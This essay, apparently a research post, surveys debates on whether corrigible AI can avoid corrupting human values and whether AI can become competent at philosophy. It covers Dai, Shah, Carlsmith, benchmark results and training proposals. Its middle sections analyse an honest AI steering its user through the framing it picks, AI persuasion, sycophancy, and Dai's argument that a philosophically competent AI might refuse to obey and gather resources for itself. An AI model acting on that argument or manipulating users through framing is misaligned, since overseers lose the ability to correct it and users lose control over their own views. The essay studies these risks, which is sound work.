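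Another commenter posed a dilemma: either nobody can ever recognize the situations that corrupt our values, and the problem has no solution, or we can recognize them, and so could an AI with an accurate model of us. But people may recognize a danger at one time and not at another. Someone may see clearly that a game would ruin her life and, after a month of playing it, sincerely call it the best thing that ever happened to her. Even a perfect model of both judgments may not settle which one the AI should follow.

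Dai worries about deliberate corruption because attack seems easier than defense. An attacker can train an AI to manipulate people by checking whether they have adopted the desired belief or begun to act in the attacker's interest. A defender's AI has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody has a comparable test for that. It could block all outside contact, but then its user would never hear arguments that might correct her. People who are certain of simple values wouldn't mind this, since they don't think they have anything to learn, so they are easier to protect than people who want to keep reflecting.

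In *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, Christiano hopes that AI systems will make money, fight wars and provide security on people's behalf, so that people can think in peace about what they want. But if people talk to each other while they think, each has a reason to manipulate the others, and he doesn't believe intent alignment solves this. He suggests that groups could deliberate separately for a long time, or agree early to rule out some kinds of manipulation, but he expects the result to be messy.

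He also grants that competition is useful, because communities that reason terribly tend to lose influence to others. Dai fears that without this pressure many communities would go permanently wrong. Christiano told him that he saw little empirical evidence that permanent backsliding would be widespread. History does seem to support Christiano, but the communities that recovered from bad ideas usually had competitors, and none of them faced AI persuaders.

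### A question with no neutral wording

An obedient AI can also influence its user's values when nobody is attacking her and everything it says is true. Suppose Ana's company has 10,000 idle copies of a digital assistant on its servers, and she asks her AI whether to delete them. Nobody knows whether the copies have experiences. Her AI is honest and can predict her reactions very accurately.

The AI could describe the copies as backups of a single program that differ only in what they did last month. It predicts that Ana would then delete them and not think about them again. Or it could describe them as 10,000 assistants, each with memories that no other has, and it predicts that she would then keep them. Let *a*(*f*) be the answer she gives when the AI frames the question in way *f*. If *a*(*f*) were the same for every honest framing, the AI could use any of them and the answer would plausibly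 be Ana's own. But with *X* for the backup framing and *Y* for the memory framing,

*a*(*X*) = delete and *a*(*Y*) = keep,

so the AI chooses her answer when it chooses its words. Her approval can't break the tie, because she would be satisfied with the advice in both cases.

Even if the AI gives Ana both descriptions, their order may affect her answer, as it did for the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments, and the AI can predict which order leads to which answer. Saying nothing favors keeping the copies, because they stay on the servers by default. The AI could act on what Ana would conclude after years of reflection, but she would have to start from some description of the copies, and her conclusion might depend on which one.

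The AI should probably tell Ana its predictions. She would learn that her view isn't settled, and she might decide to take more time or talk to friends. This is a third framing, and the AI can also predict what she would decide after hearing it, but it gives her information she would surely want. The AI could also choose its words by a fixed rule that ignores what she will decide, so that it at least isn't steering her toward an answer. But somebody has to choose the rule, and no AI can attach a warning about its predictions to every sentence in years of conversation.

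Christiano argues in *Corrigibility* that it is easier to predict whether a plan would mislead someone than to invent a clever deception. This is plausible for lies, but neither description of the copies is a lie. *The limits of corrigibility* claims more broadly that, outside a few simple examples, strong corrigibility requires working out what human values are, and that this matters more as the AI's decisions become more powerful and reach further into the future. An AI needs to know far more about Ana's values to help her think without thinking for her than to turn off when she presses a button.

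For most questions, it matters little which honest description the AI gives. If Ana asked what the servers cost to run, any honest description would lead her to about the same figure. The problem arises when her views are still unformed, and people want to defer moral questions largely because they haven't yet formed views on them.

### What Shah said in reply

Dai and Rohin Shah argued about these problems in 2019, in the comments on *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*. In a draft for his newsletter, Shah had said he was optimistic that corrigible AI would "just work". Dai objected that nobody had sketched a plausible way to prevent accidental or deliberate value corruption without first solving hard philosophical problems.

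Shah was very unsure about deliberate corruption, but he saw it as an incentive problem that strategy and policy work might solve. He was more confident about accidental corruption, because he expected overseers who care about philosophy to worry about their values drifting, as people already do. If they are cautious enough and make this clear to a corrigible AI, he thought, it will take care not to corrupt them.

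Dai doubted that cautious overseers would be in charge. Companies compete for customers, so their AIs will have to do what the customers want, which means the customers have to be cautious too. If the companies all agreed to withhold risky options, someone could leak or reinvent the technology and sell it to anyone who asked. If the AIs obeyed the companies instead, the people running the companies would have enormous power, which is itself corrupting. Even people who want to avoid risks may not know how.

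Shah agreed that AI companies would sell systems that obey their users. He hoped that most of the power would still stay with the overseers, and that broader governance would prevent users from doing much harm to everyone else. He conceded that power might corrupt the overseers. His hope depends on a small group remaining careful while it holds great power. Corrigible AI doesn't ensure this, because it would still obey them if they became careless.

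Dai next objected that in a fast-moving world a corrigible AI would have to ask its overseer many questions, which might themselves corrupt her. Shah suggested that the AI could help her develop a theory of value corruption and hold back the dangerous questions until the theory was finished. He also thought that the same questions would presumably corrupt her if she thought of them herself. But she would think of them slowly and by chance, while an AI might have hundreds for her in a week. Holding questions back is sensible when a decision can wait, though the AI would need at least a rough theory of corruption to know which ones were dangerous.

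Shah then asked why the overseer and a corrigible AI couldn't solve metaphilosophy together, if that was the most promising approach. In Shah's view, the AI's help should only make it easier. Dai repeated that solving metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem. If people had made little progress on it by the time such an AI existed, he expected AI to speed up technology far more than metaphilosophy.

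Shah saw two ways to read this. If Dai meant that AI can't help because metaphilosophy is too hard, that would be true whether or not people worked on it now, so Shah didn't think it was a reason to start. This seems too quick, because people would then have to do the work themselves and could use a head start. If Dai meant that AI won't be able to help unless people start now, Shah saw no argument for that. He said one crux was whether corrigible AI can help people with hard philosophical problems.

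Dai granted that AI might become good at philosophy without anyone intending it, as humans did, but he thought it risky to rely on this. People who hadn't solved metaphilosophy also wouldn't know whether an AI that seemed to be helping them was leading them astray. He also saw a reason to hurry, because corruption that happened before people switched to a better kind of AI would probably never be undone.

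Shah remained optimistic but took the claim out of his newsletter, admitting that he had no good arguments for it. He did offer one argument, that over the past few centuries philosophical progress seems to have improved the world faster than new technology has put people in situations they can't handle. But he acknowledged that if our ancestors' values had been corrupted, we wouldn't see it that way.

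### How much philosophy an obedient AI needs

Carlsmith gives better support for some of this optimism. He thinks an AI can recognize most plainly dangerous behavior without subtle philosophy, and that its concepts don't have to match ours exactly. Two people can understand honesty a little differently and both be honest when it matters, and the same may be true of an AI with "schmonesty", his name for a somewhat alien concept of honesty. The concept only has to withstand as much pressure as that particular AI puts on it. An AI that uses honesty to regulate its behavior, without trying to be as honest as possible, should also run into fewer bizarre cases.

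Carlsmith's main exception is manipulation. As in Ana's case, the AI can't always ask, and small differences between its concept of manipulation and ours could matter a lot. So even an AI that only follows instructions has to extend the human concept to new cases in ways we would endorse. Carlsmith expects a superintelligence to be able to do this, since it would know better than we do how humans reason about such things. He worries more about whether it would be disposed to reason that way.

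If he is right, an assistant can't be entirely free of philosophical views. An AI that avoids manipulating Ana acts on some view about what manipulation is, even if nobody wrote it down. It could still have no opinion about whether her 10,000 copies matter. So an assistant could be neutral in a weaker sense, by taking a position on how to influence people and leaving as many other questions as possible to them.

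### Whether a philosophically competent AI would obey

Better philosophy could also make an AI less safe. Carlsmith mentions an AI that starts out committed to honesty, decides upon reflection that other considerations outweigh it, and begins to deceive people. Dai has a more general argument that alignment and philosophical competence may conflict:

1. Nobody has solved metaethics, so a competent reasoner should be uncertain about the nature of values.
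2. On some plausible views, an AI should not always do what humans want.
3. So a philosophically competent AI can't be certain that it should obey us.

The problem is clearest if moral realism is true, because people who are bad at philosophy will probably sometimes give orders that conflict with objective moral truths. Alternatively, an agent's real values may be those it would hold after ideal reflection. The AI would then have real values of its own, which may differ from ours. Dai thinks a wise person who was this uncertain would accumulate useful resources and avoid moral catastrophes until someone had solved moral philosophy. A wise AI might do the same for its own sake instead of serving us. It would also be hard to justify corrigibility to such an AI, since it would often have to accept correction from people who were wrong about very important matters.

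Training an AI to obey could damage its philosophical reasoning. The AI might adopt an extreme form of moral anti-realism, because that view fits best with being sure that obedience isn't wrong. It might claim to be uncertain about ethics but never doubt its own values, or it might learn to hide its doubts. Any of these would make it a worse guide to what digital minds deserve.

Dai had only recently thought of this argument and was unsure how much weight to give it. It shows at most that a competent AI would have some doubt about whether it ought to obey, and it could still obey despite that doubt, just as people keep promises without having solved metaethics. An AI would also have reason to doubt its own philosophy, since its builders had no reliable way to check it, and this is a reason to let humans stop it. But that reason gets weaker as the AI becomes better at philosophy than the people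 it obeys.

One commenter thought that Dai's argument might assume too much by treating an AI as a single, natural agent. Developers could instead build some systems that do philosophical research but don't act on their own behalf, and others that use the results to plan for human individuals or institutions. The remaining systems could be tools that follow instructions and aren't meant to be philosophically competent. The commenter thought it was unclear whether the conflict would persist under this arrangement.

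Some of the problem would probably remain even if AIs were obedient. Suppose an AI system used for research produces a strong argument that AIs should stop obeying people who mistreat digital minds. If people decide how to respond, the outcome depends on how well they can judge the argument. If the AI systems used for planning can judge it and act on it themselves, they may develop the doubts that Dai describes. Keeping the research and planning systems separate would at least give people a chance to read the argument before any AI acted on it.

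## Whether AI will be worse at philosophy than at science

People who want AI systems to research what digital minds deserve need those systems to be good at philosophy. Dai has long worried that AI will be much better at science and engineering than at philosophy. If so, new technology would raise moral questions faster than AI could help anyone answer them. For example, engineers might learn to build digital minds, but their AI assistants, though excellent at engineering, might give only mediocre ethical advice about how to treat them.

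### Why philosophy is hard to train

Developers train a language model in two main stages. The model first learns to predict a vast amount of text, which gives it some skill at anything people often write about. Then it attempts many tasks, and developers reward the successful attempts, which makes the model more likely to repeat what worked. This second stage works very well for programming, because a computer can run the model's code against a set of tests. It also works for mathematics, where a computer can compare an answer with the known one or check a proof line by line. Each check takes little computation, so the model can practice millions of times.

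Philosophical arguments have no such check. Experts can grade them, but only slowly. When Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues graded philosophical arguments for *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), even short ones took about 5 to 15 minutes each. At ten minutes per argument, a million grades would take one person more than 80 years of full-time work. The grades still would not be final, because another expert might disagree, and both might be wrong.

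Developers therefore have little to train on in the area where Dai most wants AI to be competent. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (2026), Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues from Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, write that models are typically worse at tasks whose answers nobody can verify by experiment or proof. They cite a 2026 report by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that found AI agents had significantly worse judgment than human experts, while anecdotes suggested that the agents were exceptionally strong where progress is easy to check.

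### Copying only the visible part of philosophy

Developers might not need a check if they could train a model to imitate philosophers. Dai considers this in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, where he compares philosophy to a machine that may revise its answer at any time. He sees two problems with training a copy on such a machine's visible output when people can't work out how the machine functions. The machine may have an internal state that nobody can observe, which would make it very hard or impossible to copy. People who don't understand the original also have no good way to know that the copy will settle on the same answers.

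Let *h*(*t*) be the conclusion that philosophers would reach after *t* years of debate, and *m*(*t*) the conclusion that the model would reach. Developers can compare the two only for the years that have already happened. If *T* is the present, the most they can hope to find is that

*m*(*t*) = *h*(*t*) for all *t* ≤ *T*,

and this leaves open what happens after *T*. A model might reproduce every known argument about the moral standing of copies but give new arguments slightly different weights. After a thousand years' worth of simulated debate, it might conclude that copies don't count separately when philosophers would have concluded that they do. Weather forecasters face a similar gap between past and future data, but they find out every day how well they did. To test the model in the same way, people would have to let philosophers argue for a thousand years.

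A simpler plan is to teach the model only to evaluate arguments, and then search for the arguments it rates highest. Dai grants some chance that this would work well. But the model would not learn how philosophers come up with new ideas, for which there are few examples, or how past debates change their thinking, which nobody can observe.

Dai's argument shows that imitation isn't guaranteed to work, but it doesn't show that it will fail. Human philosophers have no such guarantee either. If two equally good philosophers would reach different conclusions after a thousand years, there is no single conclusion the model has to match. A model whose conclusions fell within the human range might be no worse a guide than a human philosopher. But many different philosophers can be expected to make at least some different mistakes, while a million copies of one model might all make the same one.

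### The comparison with hands

Dai compared philosophy to drawing in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024). Image generators at the time could produce attractive landscapes but often drew hands with four or six fingers, or two thumbs. The explanations he had seen included that hands take many poses, that a picture usually shows only part of a hand, and that most hands in the training images are tiny. Philosophy has comparable problems. Good examples are scarce and make up a small share of the training data, and a lot of the text labeled "philosophy" is unhelpful.

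However, hands have three advantages that philosophy lacks, and these led Dai to think that hands were not a very hard problem in the long run. People understand how hands work, can easily photograph more of them, and can see at once when a hand has six fingers.

Dai noted in a later comment that image generators had gotten much better at drawing hands, but added that leading models still couldn't count fingers. He gave four of them a picture with eight fingers in total. Three answered ten and one answered twelve. So developers had taught AI to draw normal hands without teaching it to notice abnormal ones. They might likewise teach it to write normal-looking philosophy without teaching it to notice a bad argument.

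One commenter suspected that the landscapes were just as wrong as the hands, and that people noticed only the hands because they are more sensitive to errors there. Dai replied that any human artist who could paint such landscapes would at least get the number of fingers right. That is a good defense of his claim about images, but the commenter's point makes the outlook for philosophy worse, because many philosophical mistakes may be as hard to notice as subtle errors in a landscape.

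Another commenter distinguished two reasons why good training data might be lacking. Good philosophy may exist but be hard to find and collect, which developers could fix with money and patience. Or people may have no clear definition of good philosophy, in which case developers couldn't collect it however much they spent. Dai gives some credence to each possibility.

### Whether philosophy is a special case

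A critic of the post asked why AI wouldn't become good at philosophy by default, by learning from the existing literature and from human feedback. The critic also expected people to notice if AI was bad at philosophy and to refuse to give it power, just as they wouldn't employ an AI mathematician that was bad at math. If the worry was that AI would produce philosophy that only looked good, the critic saw this as one case of a general problem, which is that rewarding a model for answers people like also rewards it for fooling them. For example, an AI could propose economic policies that look good but are bad. The critic thought it more productive to work on training that rewards honest and competent behavior in general.

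Dai answered that people can probably recover from bad economic policies. Prices or unemployment may rise under a bad policy, and voters can reject it, whereas a civilization that is wrong about digital minds may see no sign of its mistake. The critic is right that the problem is the same in kind and that better training methods would help in both fields. But many such methods depend on somebody eventually finding out which answers were right, so they would help least with philosophy.

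Another commenter thought that philosophical competence could wait, because advanced AI systems will be able to explore philosophy if they have the motive. He thought people only need to avoid losing control until there is "industrial production of high quality philosophy". This would solve the problem if those systems could tell good philosophy from bad, but Dai doubts that they could.

People may also start to trust AI too early. Dai worries that if AI seems to get better at philosophy without really doing so, many people will rely on it and be hard to talk out of it. Some philosophers already use it for their own work without waiting for anyone to establish that their trust is justified, though it may be. *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* (Leiter Reports, 2026) quotes the philosopher Dan Kaufman, who noticed that a number of academic philosophers were embracing AI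 in their research and that many of their colleagues sympathized.

### How AI could slow philosophy down

AI might even slow philosophical progress. Dai fears that people won't know how to defend themselves against AI systems optimized for persuasion. Even without any intent to manipulate, persuasive bad arguments could use up the attention of people looking for good ones.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose philosophers write 100 arguments about digital minds in a year, of which 20 are good. Journal reviewers accept 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, so they publish 18 good arguments and 8 bad ones. Now AI adds 1,000 arguments, of which 50 are good. The AI arguments are so polished that reviewers accept 40% of the bad ones, along with 90% of the good ones. The journals now publish 63 good arguments and 388 bad ones. A philosopher with time to read 26 arguments a year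 used to read 18 good ones and now reads about four.

Mathematicians can protect themselves better, since a computer can reject a flawed proof if someone writes it out in full detail. A philosophical argument may contain so many steps that nobody can find the bad one. Cooper and colleagues think this problem of "obfuscated arguments", first studied in other areas, is at least as relevant to philosophy. But AI could also help with reviewing. If it were as good at rejecting bad arguments as at writing them, the philosopher in the example could read more good arguments than ever. AI's ability to judge arguments therefore matters a great deal, and researchers have begun to measure it.

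### Tests of judging arguments

Early tests measured whether AI could write like a philosopher. According to *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a survey of language models in research, experts could distinguish GPT-3's philosophical texts from those of professionals such as Daniel Dennett more often than chance, but less reliably than anticipated. This was impressive for a model from 2020, but a model can imitate Dennett's style without being able to tell which of his arguments are good.

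Cooper and colleagues tested judgment directly. They collected 951 critiques, 478 of them written by models, of short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Experts graded each critique from 0 to 1, and the researchers then asked models to do the same.

In one of the texts, the author claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This critique is mistaken, because anyone can report what Aunt Dahlia believes without making a moral claim. The "ought" is hidden in the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to. Three experts gave the mistaken critique scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, while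 Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave it 0.9. The researchers call this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without thinking much.

To compare models, the researchers looked at pairs of critiques of the same text. If the expert grades are *h*₁ and *h*₂, the model's error on the pair is

|*h*₁ − *h*₂| if the model ranks the two critiques in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise.

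Ranking a terrible critique above an excellent one therefore adds much more error than misranking two similar ones. Random ranking had an average error of 0.173 over 856 pairs. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 0.146, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 0.080, less than half the error of random ranking.

These results give mixed evidence on the lag. Newer and generally more capable models were mostly better judges, so philosophical judgment improved along with other abilities. But reasoning at length before answering, which has greatly helped models with mathematics and code, made little difference. It cut the error of Claude Opus 4.1 from 0.090 to 0.086 and raised that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 0.098 to 0.112, and both changes were within the margin of error. The researchers' best guess is that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on problems with easily verifiable answers, and that it doesn't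 carry over to philosophy. Dai would expect this, though it is a guess about models from 2025.

A model could also score well on this test partly by recognizing who wrote each critique, because the model-written critiques were disproportionately weak and the long critiques that the researchers wrote were almost always strong. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a model that improved after training on the experts' grades, mostly by getting better at spotting low-quality critiques. The model kept its advantage when the researchers rewrote the critiques, so style can't explain all of the improvement.

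### Where models are close to the ceiling

The researchers have since expanded the collection to 1,461 arguments against 560 texts, and it makes up 60% of their Conceptual Reasoning Index. According to Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, a model's score on this part is the correlation between its grades and the average expert grade, multiplied by 100. Because experts disagree, the researchers expect an ideal judge to score only about 85.

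Another 20% of the index is a test of consistency. If a model gives one probability to the claim that digital minds can suffer, for example, it shouldn't give a higher one to the claim that they can suffer and that copies count separately. The researchers check 567 logical requirements of this kind. The last 20% comes from 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, many of which concern agents that interact with near copies of themselves. A perfect score on either of these parts is 100, so the ceiling for the whole index is about

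0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 73.6 ± 2.1. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, with no sign of slowing. The best models were still well below the ceilings for judging arguments and for consistency.

Claude Fable 5 correctly answered 98% of the decision theory questions that have objectively correct answers, where guessing would give 40%. The researchers also wrote 130 questions about models' attitudes, such as what to do in Newcomb's problem. In that problem, you can take a closed box, or take both it and a second box that holds a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that you would leave the second one behind. Decision theorists disagree about whether you should take both. Epoch AI notes that the score excludes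 the attitude questions because they have no objectively correct answers. The 98% therefore shows that the model can work out what follows from a theory, not that it can work out which theory is right.

AI has had similar success in mathematics, where answers can also be checked. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's newest model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, and has helped solve problems that had long been open.

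The consistency test can't catch every error, since someone can be wrong about digital minds without contradicting themselves. The grading test relies heavily on one person's judgment. Cooper graded all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments, and most had no other grader, so an AI that shared her blind spots would score higher than one that didn't. As a check, between four and six people graded about 50 of the arguments independently and then discussed them for seven or eight hours. The graders agreed with each other much more than models agreed with them. But they are a small group of researchers with similar interests, and philosophers from other traditions might grade quite differently.

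### Tests of moral reasoning

Most tests of AI's moral reasoning measure whether a model's answers match human moral attitudes, as Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* Far fewer measure whether it can reason from a principle to a verdict. A model could agree with most people about digital minds without being able to derive that view from a principle.

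*MoReBench* (2025), by Chiu and colleagues, is the most ambitious attempt to grade the reasoning itself. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy, about two-thirds of them with doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria for what good reasoning about 1,000 moral dilemmas should include or avoid. To check that the criteria didn't favor one side, two groups of experts argued for opposite conclusions on 30 of the dilemmas, and they scored almost the same. Neither a model's size nor its scores on mathematics, coding and science predicted how well it did on the dilemmas. This result fits the lag claim better than does the finding that generally stronger models are better judges of arguments.

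In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that the test underrates the models. The philosophers had written lists of considerations, but the models had to write open-ended answers, and nobody puts every relevant consideration in one answer. So for 100 of the cases, Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write lists too, and measured how much of the philosophers' lists the models covered.

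| Model | Coverage in a list (%) | Score for an open-ended answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

In another set of 100 cases, chosen to favor the philosophers, the models' lists had 2.26 times as many unique considerations as the philosophers'. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke the test's rule that criteria be general enough. When they rewrote these criteria, the models' scores rose by an average of 18.4 points. They conclude that models are much better at moral reasoning than people had thought.

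Zhu and Lazar are right that the original scores mixed up weak reasoning with a badly matched task. But their own results suggest that models find it harder to draw a reasonable conclusion from considerations than to list them. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, covered more of the philosophers' lists than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, but far fewer of its open-ended answers met the criteria. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that a list shows what a model knows, while an open-ended answer shows whether it can organize that knowledge into a reasonable conclusion. Almost any model can mention that copies of a digital mind may have separate experiences and that counting them separately would let one program outvote a town, but it is harder to decide how to count the copies given both points.

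All of these scores also depend on an AI judge, which decides whether each answer meets each criterion. Chiu and colleagues found good but imperfect agreement between its decisions and those of human experts. The judge may share some of the weaknesses of the models it grades.

### Wording and flattery

Models' moral judgments are also affected by things that shouldn't matter. Zhu and Lazar describe a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in cases that weren't very ambiguous. They also mention a 2025 study by Cheung and colleagues that found amplified cognitive biases in models' moral decisions. Human philosophers' judgments are affected by irrelevant factors too, such as the order in which they consider cases. But if one model advises millions of people, an irrelevant detail can shift the answers it gives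 all of them in the same direction.

Other studies in their survey are more favorable. Dillion and colleagues found in 2025 that an AI model could rival an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise. But perceived expertise isn't reassuring to anyone who worries about philosophy that only looks good.

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, could do particular damage in philosophy. Suppose Ana suspects that her company's digital assistants have no feelings, and a colleague suspects that they do. Each asks the same model, which gives them excellent reasons for what they already believe. Both become more confident, and each thinks an independent adviser has agreed with them. A programmer misled this way would find out when the program crashed, but Ana and her colleague may never find out. If this happened throughout a long reflection, people would become more certain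 without becoming any more likely to be right.

Cooper and colleagues had thought that training models to please users might make newer ones worse judges of arguments, and that safety training might make models less willing to question widely accepted ideas, which philosophers need to do. The newer models were better judges overall. But the models were grading anonymous critiques rather than the opinions of a user hoping for agreement, so the result is only weak evidence of how they would treat Ana.

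### The case that AI will catch up

Bentham's Bulldog estimates that current models are below the level of philosophy PhD students but above most undergraduates. This is only an impression, but it would have sounded very optimistic when GPT-3 came out. He expects future models to be at least somewhat better than the best human philosophers. He gives about 60% odds that people could in principle build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions.

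One of his reasons is that philosophers mostly don't need experiments. Once there are huge numbers of capable AI systems, biologists will still have to wait for cells to grow, while AI philosophers could argue without stopping. Philosophy might then move faster than science. But biologists can find out from experiments when they are wrong, and AI philosophers with no equivalent check could go wrong as quickly as they could make progress.

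He also points out that people can do philosophy even though natural selection never rewarded them for it. Developers can aim at philosophical competence more directly, so he expects them to do better. He thinks training an AI to be superintelligent might even make it good at philosophy without special effort. But he admits that reasoning may only make an AI's beliefs more consistent, without correcting its mistaken starting points.

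An AI's starting points might be worse than ours in some respects. An AI that can't feel pain, for example, may lack whatever insight people get from feeling it. Bentham's Bulldog replies that models learn many human intuitions from text, and that current models' answers already reflect the intuition that pointless intense pain is bad. This reply works for intuitions that most people share and often write about, but it is less helpful for questions about copied minds, where people have few settled intuitions for a model to learn.

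AI could also speed up philosophy before it can do philosophy well. Clay and Ontiveros argue in *Metaphilosophy* that AI tools could affect the subject as much as the invention of writing did, and will probably increase philosophical progress significantly. Writing helped philosophers without doing any philosophy for them, and a model that finds forgotten objections or missing premises could do the same. Shah expected in 2019 that AI's help would make metaphilosophy easier, which is plausible for similar reasons. If such tools help philosophers more than they help engineers, the gap between philosophy and technology could shrink.

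The recent scores fit this optimism fairly well. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that, if the trend continues, models will start to reach the ceiling for judging arguments around August 2027. They would then agree with the experts about as well as the experts' own disagreements allow. But that ceiling comes from human graders, so the test could not distinguish a later model that was better at philosophy than the graders from one that merely made different mistakes.

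## Proposals for building AI that does philosophy well

If human grading can't make an AI better at philosophy than people, developers who want such an AI need another way to train it and another reason to trust it. Several people have proposed ways to do this without first solving metaphilosophy, using resources that exist or might soon exist, such as expert judgment, questions with known answers, simulated people, or AI systems that argue with each other.

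### A toolkit of familiar training methods

Carlsmith thinks developers must make an AI both capable of the kind of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection and disposed to do it. He worries more about disposition, as he does with manipulation, because a superintelligence could know how humans do philosophy and not care. He still thinks work on capability could matter, because people will want philosophical help from earlier systems, which may not be good at it unless developers train them for it.

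His toolkit starts with examples of excellent human philosophy. Academic papers are not ideal, because they mostly contain general theory. He would prefer examples of people who must apply a concept to a new case while doing something else, as Ana's AI must when it decides how to describe her 10,000 idle assistants. Developers could also train related skills, such as logic, legal analysis and the forecaster's habit of being only as confident as the evidence allows.

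Experts would then grade the AI's own reasoning, since people can often judge work that they couldn't have produced. When the reasoning becomes too difficult for experts to judge, developers would use scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems. Researchers could also let an AI revise its own principles in a contained setting and see which principles it ends up with. Or they could examine its internal workings to check whether they trust the way it reasons, whatever it concludes. AI systems could help with all of this work.

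Carlsmith admits that philosophy may be harder to evaluate than other subjects where experiments are scarce. Someone who wants good forecasts about the next twenty years can grade an AI's forecasts about the next month, but ethics has no comparable set of easier questions with known answers.

Dai welcomed the essay but thought it played down the difficulties. He raised five:

1. Human examples and grades are slow and expensive to collect, and nobody has an ultimate standard to check them against. It is far from clear that existing or foreseeable methods can solve this.
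2. Human graders are not safe judges of a superhuman AI that is trying to get high grades from them.
3. Scalable oversight has been underwhelming so far, judging by public reports, and seems to face special difficulties in philosophy.
4. An AI may look competent at philosophy without having learned all the important parts of it in time.
5. People disagree so much that a lot of human philosophy must be wrong. Developers would have to impose their own tradition on everybody else, have AI reproduce every tradition on Earth, or find some compromise, and Dai finds none of these acceptable.

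Dai thinks much of this happens because we lack a good explicit understanding of what philosophy is or should be. The fifth difficulty is the hardest to solve with more money or better engineering, because it concerns which experts to hire. Another commenter on the essay suspected building reflective equilibrium into the definition of good philosophy would be a mistake, since some philosophers reject it. Carlsmith says only that philosophers typically use this method, but developers who collect typical examples would teach it to AI anyway.

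The first difficulty worried Dai partly because he thought it would be too late to stop if AI systems surpassed humans at most things but remained poor at philosophy. He later saw a narrow way out if the systems themselves realize that they are bad at philosophy and understand why this makes it dangerous to go on. He expects them to lack this insight by default, but he thinks it may be somewhat easier to teach than philosophy. That seems right, because developers can at least test whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy on questions with known answers.

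### Letting each generation grade the next

Bentham's Bulldog proposes an "escalating ladder" that would take AI beyond human experts. Philosophers first design tests and grade an AI on them, and developers adjust it until it is somewhat better than most human philosophers. That AI grades the next generation, which grades the one after it, and so on. Graders reward skill rather than agreement with their own views, so a Kantian could give high marks to a utilitarian's argument about digital minds. However, a conclusion as bad as the claim that the Earth is flat would count against the reasoning behind it.

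This works only if graders at every level can recognize philosophy that is better than their own. Bentham's Bulldog thinks they can, because it is easier to see that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit did very good work than to do work as good as his. A reader replied that this wasn't at all obvious. Many philosophers admire Parfit's arguments but reject his conclusions, so they can evidently recognize his skill without agreeing on whether he was right. A weak chess player who can't judge a grandmaster's moves can still see who wins, but philosophers have no comparable way to see which of two arguments is right.

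Moorhouse interviewed the ladder's author for Forethought's podcast and doubted that this sort of recursive self-evaluation works well enough. They also discussed whether people could tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy.

A small bias in the graders could grow as it passes up the ladder. Suppose that the arguments for and against counting copies of a digital mind separately are equally good, and that an AI initially favors each side half the time. The philosophers who grade it slightly prefer the answer that is better for humans, so they reward that answer 10% more often. If training multiplies the AI's odds of giving the answer by 1.1 in each generation, the odds after *n* generations are

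odds(*n*) = 1.1^*n*.

The AI gives the preferred answer 52% of the time after one generation, a difference hardly anyone would notice, and 72% after ten.

But an AI that has learned to favor an answer will probably also favor it when grading. Suppose that each generation of graders adds another 10% to the bias it inherited, so that the multiplier is 1.1 in the first round, 1.1² in the second, and so on. After ten generations the odds are

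1.1^(1 + 2 + … + 10) = 1.1^55 ≈ 189,

and the AI gives the preferred answer 99.5% of the time. By then it may also defend that answer far better than any human could, although the arguments are no stronger than they were at the start.

Random errors are much less dangerous. If each generation's 10% bias were equally likely to favor either side, there would be about a two-thirds chance that the tenth generation would give the preferred answer between 45% and 55% of the time. Neural networks can learn to read handwritten digits from data with twenty random labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label is slightly more common than any particular wrong one. The ladder's graders are unlikely to make random errors, because each generation learns from the one before.

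Philosophers could test every generation themselves and correct any drift they noticed, but they would miss drift toward views they already found attractive. They might also "correct" an AI that had discovered something true but strange, just as graders in Aristotle's Athens might have marked down an argument against slavery. The same Forethought episode discussed how selecting against moral conclusions that seem weird to humans could lock in something mediocre.

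### Choosing the method that works on checkable questions

Carl Shulman, who studies the consequences of advanced AI, has a plan that doesn't require anyone to grade philosophy. According to Bentham's Bulldog, who considers it arguably the most promising plan, developers would train several superintelligent AIs with different "epistemic constitutions", or rules for forming beliefs. For example, one AI might put great weight on intuitions about particular cases, while another might trust general principles. The AIs might also differ in how much fit with the data they would give up for a simpler theory. Developers would test them all on mathematics, physical science and forecasting, where people can check the answers. They would then ask the most accurate AI, or a mixture of the best ones, about ethics and other subjects in which people can't check the answers.

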